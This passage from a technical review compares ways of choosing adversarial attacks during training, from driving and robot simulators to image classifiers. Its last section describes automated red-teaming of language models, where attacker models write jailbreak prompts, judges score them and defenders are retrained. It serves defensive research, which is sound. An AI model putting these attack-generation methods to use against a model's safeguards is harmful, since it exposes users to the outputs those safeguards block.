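Vardhan and Sztipanovits also fitted a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to the starting conditions of recorded failures and drew new tests from it. This method took an average of 3,991 episodes to find a failure in the first task and 4 in the second, so it depended even more on what the training data happened to contain. Alternating between the two methods, and refitting the mixture when the predictor found a new failure, brought the averages to 3 and 5. They give no figures for how much the predictor varied between training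 runs, so it is hard to say how serious the problem is.

### Cutting easy episodes short

Amirloo Abolfathi, Yadmellat and colleagues (2021), in *CoachNet*, use a failure predictor to choose what the defender trains on. There is no attacker, and the candidates are the random starts that the environment supplies. The defender plays the first five steps of an episode. From those five states and the defender's age in training, the CoachNet network predicts the probability $f$ that the episode will end in failure within a fixed number of steps. The program lets the episode continue with probability

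$$p_{\text{accept}} = \min(f^{\alpha} + \mu,\; 1)$$

and otherwise abandons it and starts another. A rejected episode therefore takes five steps of simulation instead of a full run. The exponent $\alpha$ compensates for a network whose predictions run too high or too low. The constant $\mu$ gives every episode some chance of continuing, which matters because the network will sometimes be wrong. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\mu = 0.1$, an episode with a predicted failure probability of 0.05 continues 15% of the time, and one with 0.9 always continues.

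During training, $\mu$ rises to 1, at which point every episode continues and selection is random again. This serves the same purpose as the rising correction in prioritised experience replay. The defender trains on a disproportionate share of hard cases early on, and on the test distribution by the end.

Amirloo Abolfathi and colleagues compared two designs for the network. The simpler one passes the early states directly through a feed-forward network. The other first uses a recurrent network to predict the states in the rest of the episode, then feeds both the observed and the predicted states to the failure classifier. They tested both on three simulated walking tasks from the Roboschool suite. The table shows the average failure probability that each design predicted for episodes that failed and for those that didn't.

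| Task | With state prediction: failed | With state prediction: succeeded | Without: failed | Without: succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.88 | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.97 | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Walker2D | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\mu = 0$, these averages are also the acceptance rates. On Walker2D, the simple network would keep 57% of the failing episodes and 49% of the successful ones, which is only slightly better than random selection. The network with state prediction would keep 84% of the failing episodes and 25% of the successful ones.

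They then trained defenders for a million further steps, with and without CoachNet. The episodes CoachNet selected were harder, so the defenders trained on them earned less reward during training. But in tests on 50 random seeds, these defenders failed about half as often as those trained on random episodes, and after 500,000 steps they also earned more reward. Updating CoachNet during this phase made little difference, perhaps because the defenders' behaviour didn't change much. Amirloo Abolfathi and colleagues compared the method only with random selection, so we don't know whether replaying past failures would have worked as well.

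### Keeping attacks solvable

When an attacker constructs the scenarios, the ones most likely to cause failure may be impossible to survive. AlignADV, a driving system introduced in *From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026), addresses this by training the generator to produce solvable attacks. It then uses a learned predictor to select the scenarios that the current defender is likely to fail.

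The scenarios are nine-second recordings of real traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, replayed in a simulator where the defender controls one car. An attack changes the path of another vehicle. A trajectory-forecasting network proposes 32 possible paths for that vehicle, and the program replaces its recorded path with the one most likely to cause a collision with the defender.

A scenario $x$ is solvable if at least one policy can reach an acceptable return:

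$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi, x) \ge J_{\min}$$

Here $J(\pi, x)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in that scenario and $J_{\min}$ is a safety threshold. Nobody can check every policy, so Mei and colleagues use a single rule-based driver. It has access to the positions of all other vehicles over the next few moments. It brakes if it predicts a collision from the front or side, and accelerates if it predicts one from behind and the road ahead is clear. They count a path as solvable if this driver avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of its route.

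The test can be wrong in both directions. Another policy might avoid a crash where the rule-based driver doesn't. The driver may also avoid a crash only because it has information about the future that the defender lacks.

The generator learns from pairs of paths for the same recording, one solvable and one unsolvable. If the rule-based driver fails on all 32, the preferred path is the one on which it gets further. If it survives all 32, the program leaves the recording out. Training uses direct preference optimisation, a method originally developed for language models, with this loss for each pair:

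$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\eta \log\frac{G(m^+)}{G_0(m^+)} - \eta \log\frac{G(m^-)}{G_0(m^-)}\right)$$

$G(m)$ is the probability the generator gives path $m$, and $G_0(m)$ is the probability under the original generator, which stays fixed. The preferred path is $m^+$ and the other is $m^-$. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant $\eta$ controls how close the generator stays to the original. The loss falls when the generator makes the preferred path more likely than it originally was and the other path less likely.

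After this training, the number of unsolvable paths in a test fell from 606 to 20. The attacks stayed about as varied and as close to a collision as before, with an average minimum time to collision of 0.58 seconds. But 96% of the original generator's paths were solvable, so there were few unsolvable ones to remove. Unsolvable paths may be more common in actual training, because the program picks the most dangerous path out of each set of 32.

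### Predicting success from critics and test actions

AlignADV's predictor estimates the defender's chance of success in a scenario without running the simulator. Part of its input is what Mei and colleagues call a behavioural fingerprint, which consists of the steering and acceleration that the current defender chooses in each of 149 traffic situations, some typical and some close to a collision. These 298 numbers describe how the defender drives in general. A small network given only these numbers predicted a policy's average success rate across the library with a mean error of about two percentage points.

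To predict success in a scenario, the program takes 20 moments from an earlier drive through it and has the current defender choose an action for each. It then collects six Q-values for each action. Two come from the defender's own critics, which its learning algorithm trains as a pair, and four come from the paired critics of two expert policies trained in advance. The program uses the expert critics because the defender's own tend to be too optimistic early in training. However, an expert's Q-value assumes that the expert takes over after the action, and the defender may not drive as well as the expert.

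A network with an attention mechanism predicts the probability of success, $\hat p$, from the fingerprint, the actions, the Q-values and summary statistics of the Q-values. Its training data comes from policies saved at different stages of learning. The network takes the 20 moments from one saved policy's drive and learns to predict whether the next saved policy succeeds. It stays frozen while the new defender trains, so it assumes, much as Uesato and colleagues do, that the new defender resembles the policies in the data.

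The table shows how well the predictor did with various parts removed. The ranking score is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. The last column shows how often the defender did fail in the 10% of cases where the predictor was most confident of failure.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Ranking score | Correct among most confident failures |
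|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.729 | 0.786 | 0.885 |
| No fingerprint | 0.728 | 0.781 | 0.874 |
| Defender's critics only | 0.718 | 0.777 | 0.863 |
| Experts' critics only | 0.714 | 0.773 | 0.858 |
| No step-by-step Q-values | 0.697 | 0.754 | 0.865 |
| No Q-value statistics | 0.698 | 0.752 | 0.836 |
| Minimum Q-value alone | 0.654 | 0.674 | 0.796 |

Most of the useful information comes from the critics. Removing the fingerprint barely worsens the predictions, and using either set of critics alone works nearly as well as using both. A single Q-value is a much weaker predictor than the network, although four in five of the Q-value's most confident failure predictions are correct.

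Every 25,000 steps, the program updates its predictions for the whole library. It then draws scenarios with probability proportional to $1-\hat p$, so a scenario with a predicted success of 0.1 is nine times as likely to be drawn as one with 0.9. The weight is highest when the defender seems certain to fail, whereas the learnability score $p(1-p)$ is highest at $p = 0.5$. The solvability training is essential because the sampling rule would otherwise give the most weight to impossible scenarios.

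After drawing a scenario, the program may create a new attack from it before the defender drives. With the published settings, the chance of this rises from zero to 90% by the halfway point of training. In the second half, therefore, the defender mostly faces new attacks, and the predictor has scored only the scenarios they were made from.

### Better scenarios or better selection?

Mei and colleagues trained defenders on 382 recordings and tested them on 98 others, both as recorded and with attacks added. Their comparisons separate the effect of the generator from that of the predictor. Static selection uses a fixed measure of each scenario's complexity and risk, while history-based selection uses the defender's past results in each scenario. The last column gives the number of training steps needed to bring the crash rate in normal traffic below 16%.

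| Attacks in training | Selection | Crashes, normal traffic | Crashes, under attack | Steps to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | 18.7% | 40.3% | Not reached |
| Original generator | Random | 16.0% | 35.8% | 950,002 |
| Solvable generator | Random | 14.8% | 33.3% | 692,842 |
| Solvable generator | Static | 14.7% | 35.5% | 876,497 |
| Solvable generator | History-based | 14.9% | 35.0% | 913,249 |
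| Solvable generator | Predicted success | 11.8% | 31.4% | 564,274 |

AlignADV's claimed saving of up to 40.6% of training steps comes from comparing the last row with the original generator under random selection. The solvable generator alone accounts for two thirds of that saving. With that generator, the predictor reached the target in 18.6% fewer steps than random selection. When the target was based on completing the route, the predictor saved only 3% of steps.

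The full system needed 30.9% fewer steps than the original generator to bring the crash rate under attack below 36%, and selection accounted for most of the reduction in steps. These counts exclude preparation, including the rule-based driver's test runs and the drives that supplied the predictor's training data.

Selecting attacks by predicted success lowered the final crash rate by 3.0 percentage points in normal traffic and 1.9 under attack, compared with random selection. The 1.9-point gain is smaller than the full system's standard deviation across training runs, which was 3.5 points. Static and history-based selection did no better than random selection in normal traffic and somewhat worse under attack, which supports the argument for predicting the current defender's chances instead of relying on fixed or outdated scores. Mei and colleagues didn't test the TD-error curriculum of Abouelazm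 and colleagues. They also didn't combine their predictor with the original generator, which would have shown how much the selection depends on solvable attacks.

### Scoring attacks by rule

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) presents ADV-0, a system that selects attacks without a learned scorer. It uses the same simulator and traffic dataset as AlignADV, and Wei Ma and Jian Sun worked on both. The choice is again among possible paths for another vehicle. For each path, the program takes the defender's most recent drives in that traffic situation, lays the new path over them, and works out the reward from geometry, such as progress along the road and overlap between vehicles. The average over those drives is the estimated return $\hat J$. The program then draws path $i$ with probability

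$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(-\hat J_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(-\hat J_j/\tau)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the draw favours damaging attacks. A path whose estimated return is 0.1 lower than another's is 2.7 times as likely to be drawn at $\tau = 0.1$, but only 2% more likely at $\tau = 5$. A value of 0.1 gave the best defenders. Near zero, the program always chose the most damaging attack, which seems to have overwhelmed the defender early in training. At 5, selection was nearly random and exposed weaknesses less consistently.

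The estimate uses recorded drives, so it ignores any braking or swerving in response to the new path. The rule still agreed reasonably well with full simulation, ordering 80% of pairs of attacks correctly in a test with 12,800 simulated drives in which the defender could react. The attacks it selected left the defender with a return of 29.9, compared with 27.6 for attacks selected by running the simulator on every candidate.

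Training the generator with the rule also gave a lower and steadier loss than training it with a learned reward model. That loss measures how well the generator fits the scorer's preferences, so it isn't direct evidence about the defender's robustness. The paper leaves using a critic's Q-values for future work.

Like AlignADV, ADV-0 trains its generator on preferences, but in the opposite direction, favouring the path that gives the defender the lower return. A penalty keeps the paths close to normal traffic, but ADV-0 does not test whether the defender could escape. Mei and colleagues object to this kind of safeguard because a manoeuvre can be plausible for the other driver and still leave the defender no way to avoid a crash.

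Even so, ADV-0 produced more robust defenders than the older methods it was compared with. Its defenders crashed in 24.0% of drives, averaged over six learning algorithms and five kinds of test traffic. The average was 27.9% for defenders trained with CAT, an earlier method that picks the path most likely to cause a collision. Against CAT's attacks, the ADV-0 defenders crashed in 27.1% of drives and the CAT defenders in 31.3%. Without the generator's preference training, ADV-0's average was 25.8%, so about half of its advantage over CAT came from how it scores and samples the paths. Nobody has compared ADV-0 directly with AlignADV, and their crash rates come from different tests.

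## How can a learned scorer choose the strength, type or timing of an attack?

The driving systems above choose between whole scenarios. An attack on sensor readings or pixels leaves the scenario unchanged, and the scorer chooses the size, type and timing of the attack. There are few options, so the scorer can rate them all, but the best one depends on the state or image under attack and on how far the defender's training has progressed.

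### Why one strength doesn't suit every state

A trainer can tune a single attack strength for an image classifier and raise it as the classifier improves, because each image is a separate problem. Schott and colleagues argue that this works badly in reinforcement learning, where a mistake at one step changes every state that follows. In their example, an attack weak enough to let the agent cross a bridge is too weak to teach it anything on open ground.

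What the agent should learn also depends on which other routes are available. If another route is only slightly worse, the agent should learn to avoid the bridge, and strong attacks near the bridge are useful. If there is no other route, attacks on the bridge have to stay mild.

Schott and colleagues therefore set a limit on the damage in each state. An attack $\xi$ is $\alpha$-reward-preserving for state $s$ and action $a$ if

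$$Q^*_{\xi}(s,a) \;\ge\; Q^*_{\text{worst}}(s,a) + \alpha\left(Q^*_{\text{none}}(s,a) - Q^*_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\right)$$

Each $Q^*$ is the expected return of the best possible policy under the attack $\xi$, the worst permitted attack, or no attack. $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the exponent in prioritised replay. At $\alpha = 0$ every permitted attack qualifies, and at $\alpha = 1$ only attacks that do not lower the best policy's expected return qualify.

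Suppose the return is 100 without an attack and 20 under the worst one. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a return of $20 + 0.5 \times 80 = 60$ must remain achievable. If the predicted returns at strengths 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 are 90, 70 and 55, the program picks 0.2, the strongest attack with a predicted return of at least 60. On a narrow bridge where the best and worst returns are also 100 and 20, the predictions might be 65, 30 and 22, and the program would pick 0.1.

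The condition preserves a share of the gap between the two extremes, not a share of the full return. If it preserved half of the full return, the threshold would be 50, and the strongest attack in the first case would have passed.

### How alpha changes what the defender learns

The choice of $\alpha$ also affects which route the defender learns to prefer. Suppose a short route is worth 100 without attacks and 20 under the worst attack, a longer one is worth 90 and 50, and the attacks lower each value exactly to its threshold. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the short route is worth 60 and the long one 70, so the defender learns to take the long one. At $\alpha = 0.8$, the values are 84 and 82, so it keeps to the short one.

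Apart from a correction for attacks that don't reach the threshold exactly, the defender switches when the gain in the worst case exceeds $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times the loss in normal conditions. Here the gain is 30 and the loss is 10, so the defender switches when $\alpha$ is below 0.75.

The range of permitted attacks also affects whether the defender switches routes. If the worst attack is so strong that it reduces every route to the same minimum, the long route has no worst-case advantage and the defender never switches to it. Schott and colleagues prove that the best policy is then the same with and without the attacks. The defender can still learn to recover from misleading readings, but it doesn't learn to avoid dangerous places.

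They illustrate the opposite failure in a small grid world, using a planning algorithm that is given the effects of every action. When the algorithm plans for the worst attack in every state, its agent avoids the path to the goal. With the reward-preserving limit at $\alpha = 0.3$, the agent reaches the goal.

### Using a critic to set the strength

To apply the condition, the program separates the direction of an attack from its magnitude. A sensor reading $x$ becomes

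$$x' = x + \eta A$$

where $A$ is a direction of length 1 and $\eta$ is the strength. Any existing attack method can supply the direction. That leaves only one number to choose, and the program can test its whole list of 40 strengths on the critic without running the simulator.

The critic $Q((s,a),\eta)$ predicts the return if the attacker uses strength $\eta$ now and reward-preserving attacks from then on. In the example, the maximum strength left a return of 55 because milder attacks followed it, whereas the worst case of 20 is the return under the strongest attack at every step. For attacks on sensor readings, the program has to set the strength before the defender acts, so the critic takes only the state and the strength as input.

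The returns of the best possible policy are unknown, so the program instead uses a reference policy, a copy of the defender whose parameters lag slightly behind. The limit therefore depends on the returns a recent version of the defender can achieve, and an attack that is too strong now may be allowed once the defender improves. AlignADV similarly uses one rule-based driver as a stand-in to decide whether a scenario is solvable.

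A second critic network predicts the return when the strength stays constant for the rest of the episode. Its predictions at zero and full strength give the two extremes. Both networks learn from TD errors on the steps the defender takes during training, with a correction for how likely the reference policy was to take the same action. They must keep learning while the defender changes, because outdated critics can cause the chosen strengths to drop to zero or jump to the maximum, and the defender may lose its robustness.

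The program treats the strength it picks, $\eta^*$, as a limit and draws the strength it applies from an exponential distribution, set so that 99% of draws fall below that limit. Most attacks are therefore far weaker than the limit. With a limit of 0.2, the average strength is about 0.043, and half of the draws are below 0.03. The program samples this way because the critics need examples from the whole range to predict well. Schott and colleagues accept that this is more cautious than using $\eta^*$ every time, and suggest a lower $\alpha$ to compensate.

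### Results against fixed and random strengths

Schott and colleagues ran their experiments on HalfCheetah, a simulated runner. The defender trained for 20 million steps without attacks and another 30 million with attacks on its sensor readings. They ran each setting with three random seeds and tested each saved version of a defender over 20 episodes.

They first tested the critic on a defender that was no longer learning. As intended, lower values of $\alpha$ produced stronger attacks and lower returns, while values near 1 left the return almost unchanged. In adversarial training, defenders did well across the full range of test strengths when $\alpha$ was between 0.3 and 0.7, and best at 0.6. Defenders trained with more extreme values were robust over a narrower range of strengths.

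Defenders trained at a fixed strength withstood attacks of about that strength but did worse against much weaker or stronger ones. Defenders trained at strengths drawn uniformly at random were robust over a wider range. The defender trained with $\alpha = 0.6$ earned more than the uniformly trained ones at every test strength and when there was no attack.

Two other ways of choosing the attack's direction gave similar results. One adds random noise, and the other follows a gradient that changes the defender's action without regard to that action's value. Across the three attacks, some defenders trained for a particular strength did slightly better than the reward-preserving defender at that strength, but they did worse than it without attacks or under stronger ones.

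This result is promising, but it comes from one robot and three seeds. Schott and colleagues also searched over three settings for their method ($\alpha$, the maximum strength used to set the limit, and a higher cap on the strengths drawn), whereas the uniform baseline had only its maximum strength to tune.

A more serious gap is that the two methods also differ in their mix of attack strengths. Uniform selection draws strong and weak attacks equally often, while the reward-preserving method draws mostly weak ones and occasionally a strong one. A fairer baseline would draw from the reward-preserving method's mix without using the state. If it did equally well, the benefit would come from the mix, not from the critic's judgement of individual states.

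### Choosing settings for each image

*LAS-AT* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) trains a strategy network alongside an image classifier. For each image, the network chooses three settings for projected gradient descent: the largest permitted change to a pixel, the size of each step and the number of steps. The method trains on all the images, so it addresses a different problem from choosing which images to attack.

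The strategy network's reward has three parts. Let $x_a$ be the image after an attack with the chosen settings, and let $\theta'$ be the classifier's parameters after one training step on $x_a$. The reward is

$$L(\theta, x_a) \;-\; 2\,L(\theta', x_{\text{std}}) \;-\; 4\,L(\theta', x)$$

where $L$ is the classifier's loss, $x_{\text{std}}$ is the image under a standard attack with fixed settings, and $x$ is the original image. The first term rewards attacks that fool the classifier now. The other two reward attacks that leave the classifier better at withstanding the standard attack and at recognising unaltered images.

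These last two terms measure what a single training step achieved, which is closer to learnability than a loss or a TD error is. They also take extra computation, since the program must make the trial update and then attack the classifier again. The strategy network isn't strictly a critic, because it outputs probabilities for the settings and doesn't predict the reward. The number of attack steps is a whole number, so no gradient can pass through it, and the network learns by trial and error, making settings more likely after a high reward.

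On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, ordinary adversarial training with fixed settings reached 51.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, a demanding suite of test attacks. Learned settings raised this to 53.6%. Adding the strategy network to two stronger training methods gave gains of 0.8 and 1.6 percentage points.

Jia and colleagues tested the method on a smaller classifier. Under a ten-step attack, its accuracy was 53.2% with fixed settings, 53.9% when the strategy network was rewarded only for fooling it, and 54.3% with the full reward. Nearly two thirds of the improvement therefore came without the terms that measure learning, but differences this small could partly be chance, and the paper doesn't report the spread over training runs. Training with the strategy network took 365 minutes, compared with 261 for fixed settings.

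The strategy network also increased the attack strength during training without a preset schedule. Early on, it used the whole range of permitted pixel changes, from 3 to 15 on a 255-point scale. By the end, it mostly used a few large values.

Jia and colleagues compared LAS-AT with random search and two automatic methods for tuning the same settings. LAS-AT gave the most robust classifier under every test attack. But random search normally means looking for good settings, not drawing new ones at random for each image, so the comparison may not show how much of the gain comes from varying the settings alone.

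A2, an automated attacker that Xu, Zhu and colleagues published in the same year, also learns during training which attack steps to use. Its objective, much like the first term of LAS-AT's reward, favours stronger perturbations against the current classifier.

### Choosing among types of attack

Robustness to one type of attack often doesn't carry over to another. In *Calibrated Adversarial Sampling*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) took a classifier that already resisted one kind of pixel change and trained it further against 11 attack types, one after another. Training on small pixel changes helped against most realistic distortions, such as fog or blur, but training on the distortions usually made the classifier worse at resisting small pixel changes. Across all pairs of attacks, the total loss in robustness was larger than the total gain.

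Calibrated Adversarial Sampling (CAS) treats the choice of attack type as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. The player has to divide a limited number of plays between machines that have paid well and machines that are still largely untested. In CAS, each of 21 attack types is a machine, and the payout is the improvement in robustness after training on it.

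The reward for a type has two parts. The first is how quickly the classifier's loss on that type has been falling over the type's most recent uses. The program takes logarithms of the losses first, so types with large losses don't dominate. The loss is flat both for attacks the classifier already resists and for attacks it can't learn to resist, so neither kind gets much reward.

The second part is the effect on other types. Suppose the loss on snow was 2.0 when the program last used snow and is 1.8 now, and the program used fog three times and blur once in between. The improvement is $\log(2.0/1.8) = 0.105$. Fog gets three quarters of the credit, 0.079, and blur gets the remaining 0.026. If the loss had gone up, they would have shared a penalty in the same proportions. The method is rough because blur might have caused the whole change, but it takes almost no computation.

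The program then draws type $v$ with probability

$$P(v) \;\propto\; w_v\left[\exp(10\,R_v) + \sqrt{\frac{2\log N}{N_v}}\,\right]$$

where $R_v$ is the total reward, $N_v$ is how often the program has drawn that type, $N$ is the number of draws so far, and $w_v$ is a weight the user sets. The square root raises the probability of types that the program has rarely tried. Suppose that after 1,000 draws, two equally weighted types have each come up 48 times. If one has a reward of 0.1 and the other a reward of zero, the first is about twice as likely to be drawn next. The scorer consists of these running estimates, with no critic network.

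Wang and colleagues compared CAS with three other ways of choosing the attack type: a fixed order, random selection with fixed probabilities, and a method that favours the types the classifier currently handles worst. The table shows accuracy under attack as a weighted average over the 21 types and five training runs. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

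| Dataset | Before further training | Fixed order | Random | Favouring weak types | CAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 33.5% | 51.2% | 51.4% | 51.5% | 51.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 16.6% | 27.1% | 27.5% | 27.6% | 28.0% |
| SVHN | 40.2% | 53.0% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 57.8% |

Almost all of the improvement comes from training on many types of attack, however the program chooses them. On CIFAR-10, random selection raised accuracy by 17.9 points and CAS raised it by 18.3. On the two CIFAR datasets, CAS's advantage over random selection is about equal to the standard deviation between runs. On SVHN, the advantage is 1.9 points, more than twice the standard deviation, so guided selection probably helped there.

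CAS also took only about 1% longer than random selection, so even a small gain takes little extra time. Training on all the attack types at once took about 20 times as long and gave no better results.

On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues gave three kinds of small pixel change six times the weight of every other attack. Random selection gave higher accuracy on those three, 53.8% against 52.9% for CAS, but CAS made up the difference in the average by doing better on the other 18. When they multiplied the reward in the formula by 50 instead of 10, CAS's accuracy on the three priority attacks fell to 50.6%. Giving the scorer too much influence can therefore lower accuracy on the attacks that the user cares about most.

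The paper says it targets unforeseen attacks, which here means attacks missing from the classifier's original training. CAS trains on the same 21 attack types used in the test, so the results show how well it balances known attacks but are not evidence of robustness to new ones.

### Choosing when to attack

The timing of an attack can also be a setting. In *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) train a simulated car to turn left across oncoming traffic while an attacker may alter its observations in at most 5 of the 30 steps in an episode. They argue that driving is dangerous only at a few moments, and that a defender under constant attack sees too little normal traffic to learn how to drive in it.

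At each step, the attacker's network chooses whether to attack and, if so, a target acceleration for the car. Its input includes the number of attacks it has left. A gradient procedure then searches for a small change to the car's 26 input numbers that will produce that acceleration. The attacker gets a reward of 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, so it gets no reward for using attacks just to slow the car down.

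The attacker's critic predicts this reward, but it only helps to train the attacker and doesn't directly choose when to attack. On steps without an attack, the program updates only the decision to wait, because the acceleration the attacker would have requested had no effect.

With so few attacks, the defender could easily learn too little from them, so the program stores attacked and normal steps in separate replay buffers and draws half of each training batch from each buffer. If the attacker uses all five attacks in a full-length episode, each attacked step is sampled five times as often as a normal one. The half-and-half split is fixed and doesn't depend on a score. A constraint also keeps the defender's choice of action under attack close to what it would have been with the true observation.

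The table shows how often the car crashed when the attacker was limited to five steps, for three sizes of permitted change. The first two methods had no adversarial training, and the third trained under continuous attack.

| Defender | No attack | Limit 0.03 | Limit 0.05 | Limit 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard actor-critic | 10.8% | 56.7% | 87.0% | 90.8% |
| Actor-critic with a safety constraint | 3.7% | 31.8% | 50.5% | 61.3% |
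| Earlier robust method | 18.3% | 51.8% | 57.8% | 65.2% |
| Training with timed attacks | 0.0% | 3.7% | 4.4% | 38.7% |

These differences are large and were consistent over five training seeds. But the test favours the winning defender, because it uses the same kind of attacker that defender trained against. The winning defender also drives more slowly, averaging 11.0 metres per second without attacks, compared with 12.6 to 13.0 for the other methods tested, so some of its safety may come from general caution.

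The only variant that changes the timing removes the limit of five attacks, so the attacker can strike at every step during training. The resulting defender did much worse than the original, both under timed attacks and without attacks. When Wei and colleagues tested both defenders under continuous attack, the original crashed about 27 percentage points less often but also completed the turn 6.5 points less often, so more of its drives must have ended with neither a crash nor a completed turn.

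This comparison changes the number of attacks, their timing, and how much normal driving the defender sees. Wei and colleagues don't test an attacker that strikes at five random steps per episode, which would isolate the effect of timing. They also don't remove the separate buffers or the constraint on the defender's actions one at a time. A few attacks, replayed often, might give much the same result whatever their timing.

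Wei and colleagues' method does nearly the opposite of what Schott and colleagues recommend. Schott and colleagues' critic weakens the attack where a mistake would be hard to recover from, while Wei and colleagues' attacker learns to save its attacks for those moments. Wei and colleagues limit the number and size of the changes but don't check whether a crash was avoidable. With the largest changes, their defender still crashed in 38.7% of drives, and without that check, there is no way to tell how many of those crashes a better driver could have prevented.

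## How are attacks selected when language models are trained against them?

When the defender is a language model, a candidate attack is usually a prompt. A driving simulator records a collision automatically, but another model usually has to read a text answer to determine whether it is harmful. This judge, a model or classifier, reads the prompt and the defender's answer and rates whether the attack worked. A predictive critic estimates the chance of success from the prompt alone, before the defender answers. The training methods described below use scores obtained after the defender responds.

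Judging a prompt takes far more computation than predicting the result with a critic, because the defender has to write an answer first. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, scored 5,000 prompts by sampling 64 answers to each and giving every answer to three judges, which required 320,000 answers and 960,000 judgements for each defender. Training a critic on 1,000 of those prompts would take 64,000 answers, and scoring the other 4,000 would take one quick prediction each. The critic would also need new answers whenever the defender changed enough to make the critic's predictions unreliable.

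A faster judge saves only part of the time, because the defender still has to produce each answer before any judge can assess it. Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, timed models that checked whether an attack contained a required piece of personal data. The median time was 3.6 seconds for Opus 4.8, a general-purpose language model, and 0.18 seconds for TypeSafe Jev, a model built to return decisions instead of text. On a different task, judging answers, a small local model called Laya took 0.027 seconds.

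*Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (2023) uses a predictive critic. It tests a random sample from a fixed pool of prompts, then fits the scores with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both a prediction and its uncertainty. It picks the next batch by expected improvement and variety, tests it, and refits the model. The purpose is to find failures with few queries, not to train the defender.

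### Pooling attacks and retraining the defender

*MART* (2023), an early training loop, trained an attacker model and the defender together over several rounds. In each round, it kept the prompts whose answers fell below a safety threshold and had the attacker write more like them. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) also uses a threshold and retrains the defender while the search is still running.

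The attacker is a language model that writes prompts. The defender answers each one, and a safety classifier estimates the probability that the answer is harmful. This probability is the attacker's reward, and the program adds prompts that score above a threshold to a pool. At regular intervals, the program fine-tunes the defender on the pool, pairing each prompt with a refusal that the defender wrote when instructed to refuse. It then resets the attacker to its original weights and clears the attacker's replay buffer, but keeps the pool.

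Retraining changes which attacks can enter the pool next. The defender refuses prompts like those already collected, so such prompts score low and the attacker has to find different ones. After five rounds, the attacker learns to imitate the whole pool, and the final defender trains on 1,024 of its prompts.

Yun and colleagues tested four defenders with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters against prompts from all the attack methods they compared. On average, the defenders withstood 39.6% of attacks before training and 99.7% after training with the new method. Defenders trained with the same type of attacker, but without retraining during the search, withstood 91.0%. About 31% of the new method's attacks got past these defenders, while only 0.07% of the attacks found without retraining got past defenders trained with the new method.

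These figures probably overstate general robustness because the test includes attacks from the method's own attacker, and the classifier that scored attacks during the search is also used to judge whether the defender withstood them. The comparison shows the value of retraining the defender and resetting the attacker, but it doesn't test the threshold against random selection from the same prompts.

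Yun and colleagues also used the prompts found against the smallest defender to train nine other models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, and each then withstood at least 97% of attacks. Retraining during the search added about 6% to the training time. The smallest defender improved slightly on five of six tests of general ability and lost 0.6 points on the other. None of these tests measures whether it refuses harmless requests, which is a risk when every training answer is a refusal.

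### Training on attacks as they appear

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains one model as both attacker and defender, with no pool of attacks to select from. The attacker rewrites a seed prompt, which is harmful half the time and harmless otherwise, and the defender answers the result. A judge, WildGuard, then labels whether the prompt was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the defender refused. The defender earns reward for safe answers, for refusing harmful prompts and for answering harmless ones. The attacker earns the opposite rewards, plus a bonus for keeping harmful seeds harmful and harmless seeds harmless.

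The program uses each attack as soon as the model has written it, so there is no separate selection step. The training algorithm has no critic. It subtracts the average reward for the same role from each reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation. As a side effect, some attacks influence training more than others. If the defender gets 1 for each success and −1 for each failure, and succeeds nine times in ten, the average is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.6. A success then counts for 0.33 and a failure for −3, so each failure has nine times the weight of a success.

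The table shows results before and after training for four ordinary models and one whose safety training had been removed. The first column of results gives the success rate of harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a dataset of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). The second gives the share of harmless but jailbreak-like prompts that the defender answered. The last measures chat quality by how often the defender's answers beat GPT-4o's.

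| Defender | Jailbreaks that worked | Harmless prompts answered | Chat win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6% → 53.9% | 99.2% → 96.6% | 21.1% → 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% → 48.9% | 99.2% → 97.9% | 33.4% → 34.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2% → 37.2% | 99.2% → 96.9% | 36.9% → 38.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% → 21.4% | 98.4% → 93.6% | 24.7% → 21.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safety removed | 99.1% → 24.0% | 99.2% → 80.6% | 19.7% → 16.3% |

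The seed prompts also came from WildJailbreak, so attacks from other sources are a better test. On Qwen2.5-14B, training halved the success rate of an attack that repeatedly refines one prompt, from 21.8% to 10.8%. It had less effect on a multi-turn attack planned by GPT-4o, whose success rate fell from 76% to 66%.

To test whether the attacker needs to adapt, Mickel Liu and colleagues trained another Qwen2.5-14B defender on a fixed set of attacks. Both defenders also trained on ordinary conversations to preserve chat quality. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 50.5% of the time against the defender trained on fixed attacks and 37.2% of the time against the one trained through self-play. This is evidence for generating attacks that adapt to the defender, but it doesn't show how best to choose among existing attacks.

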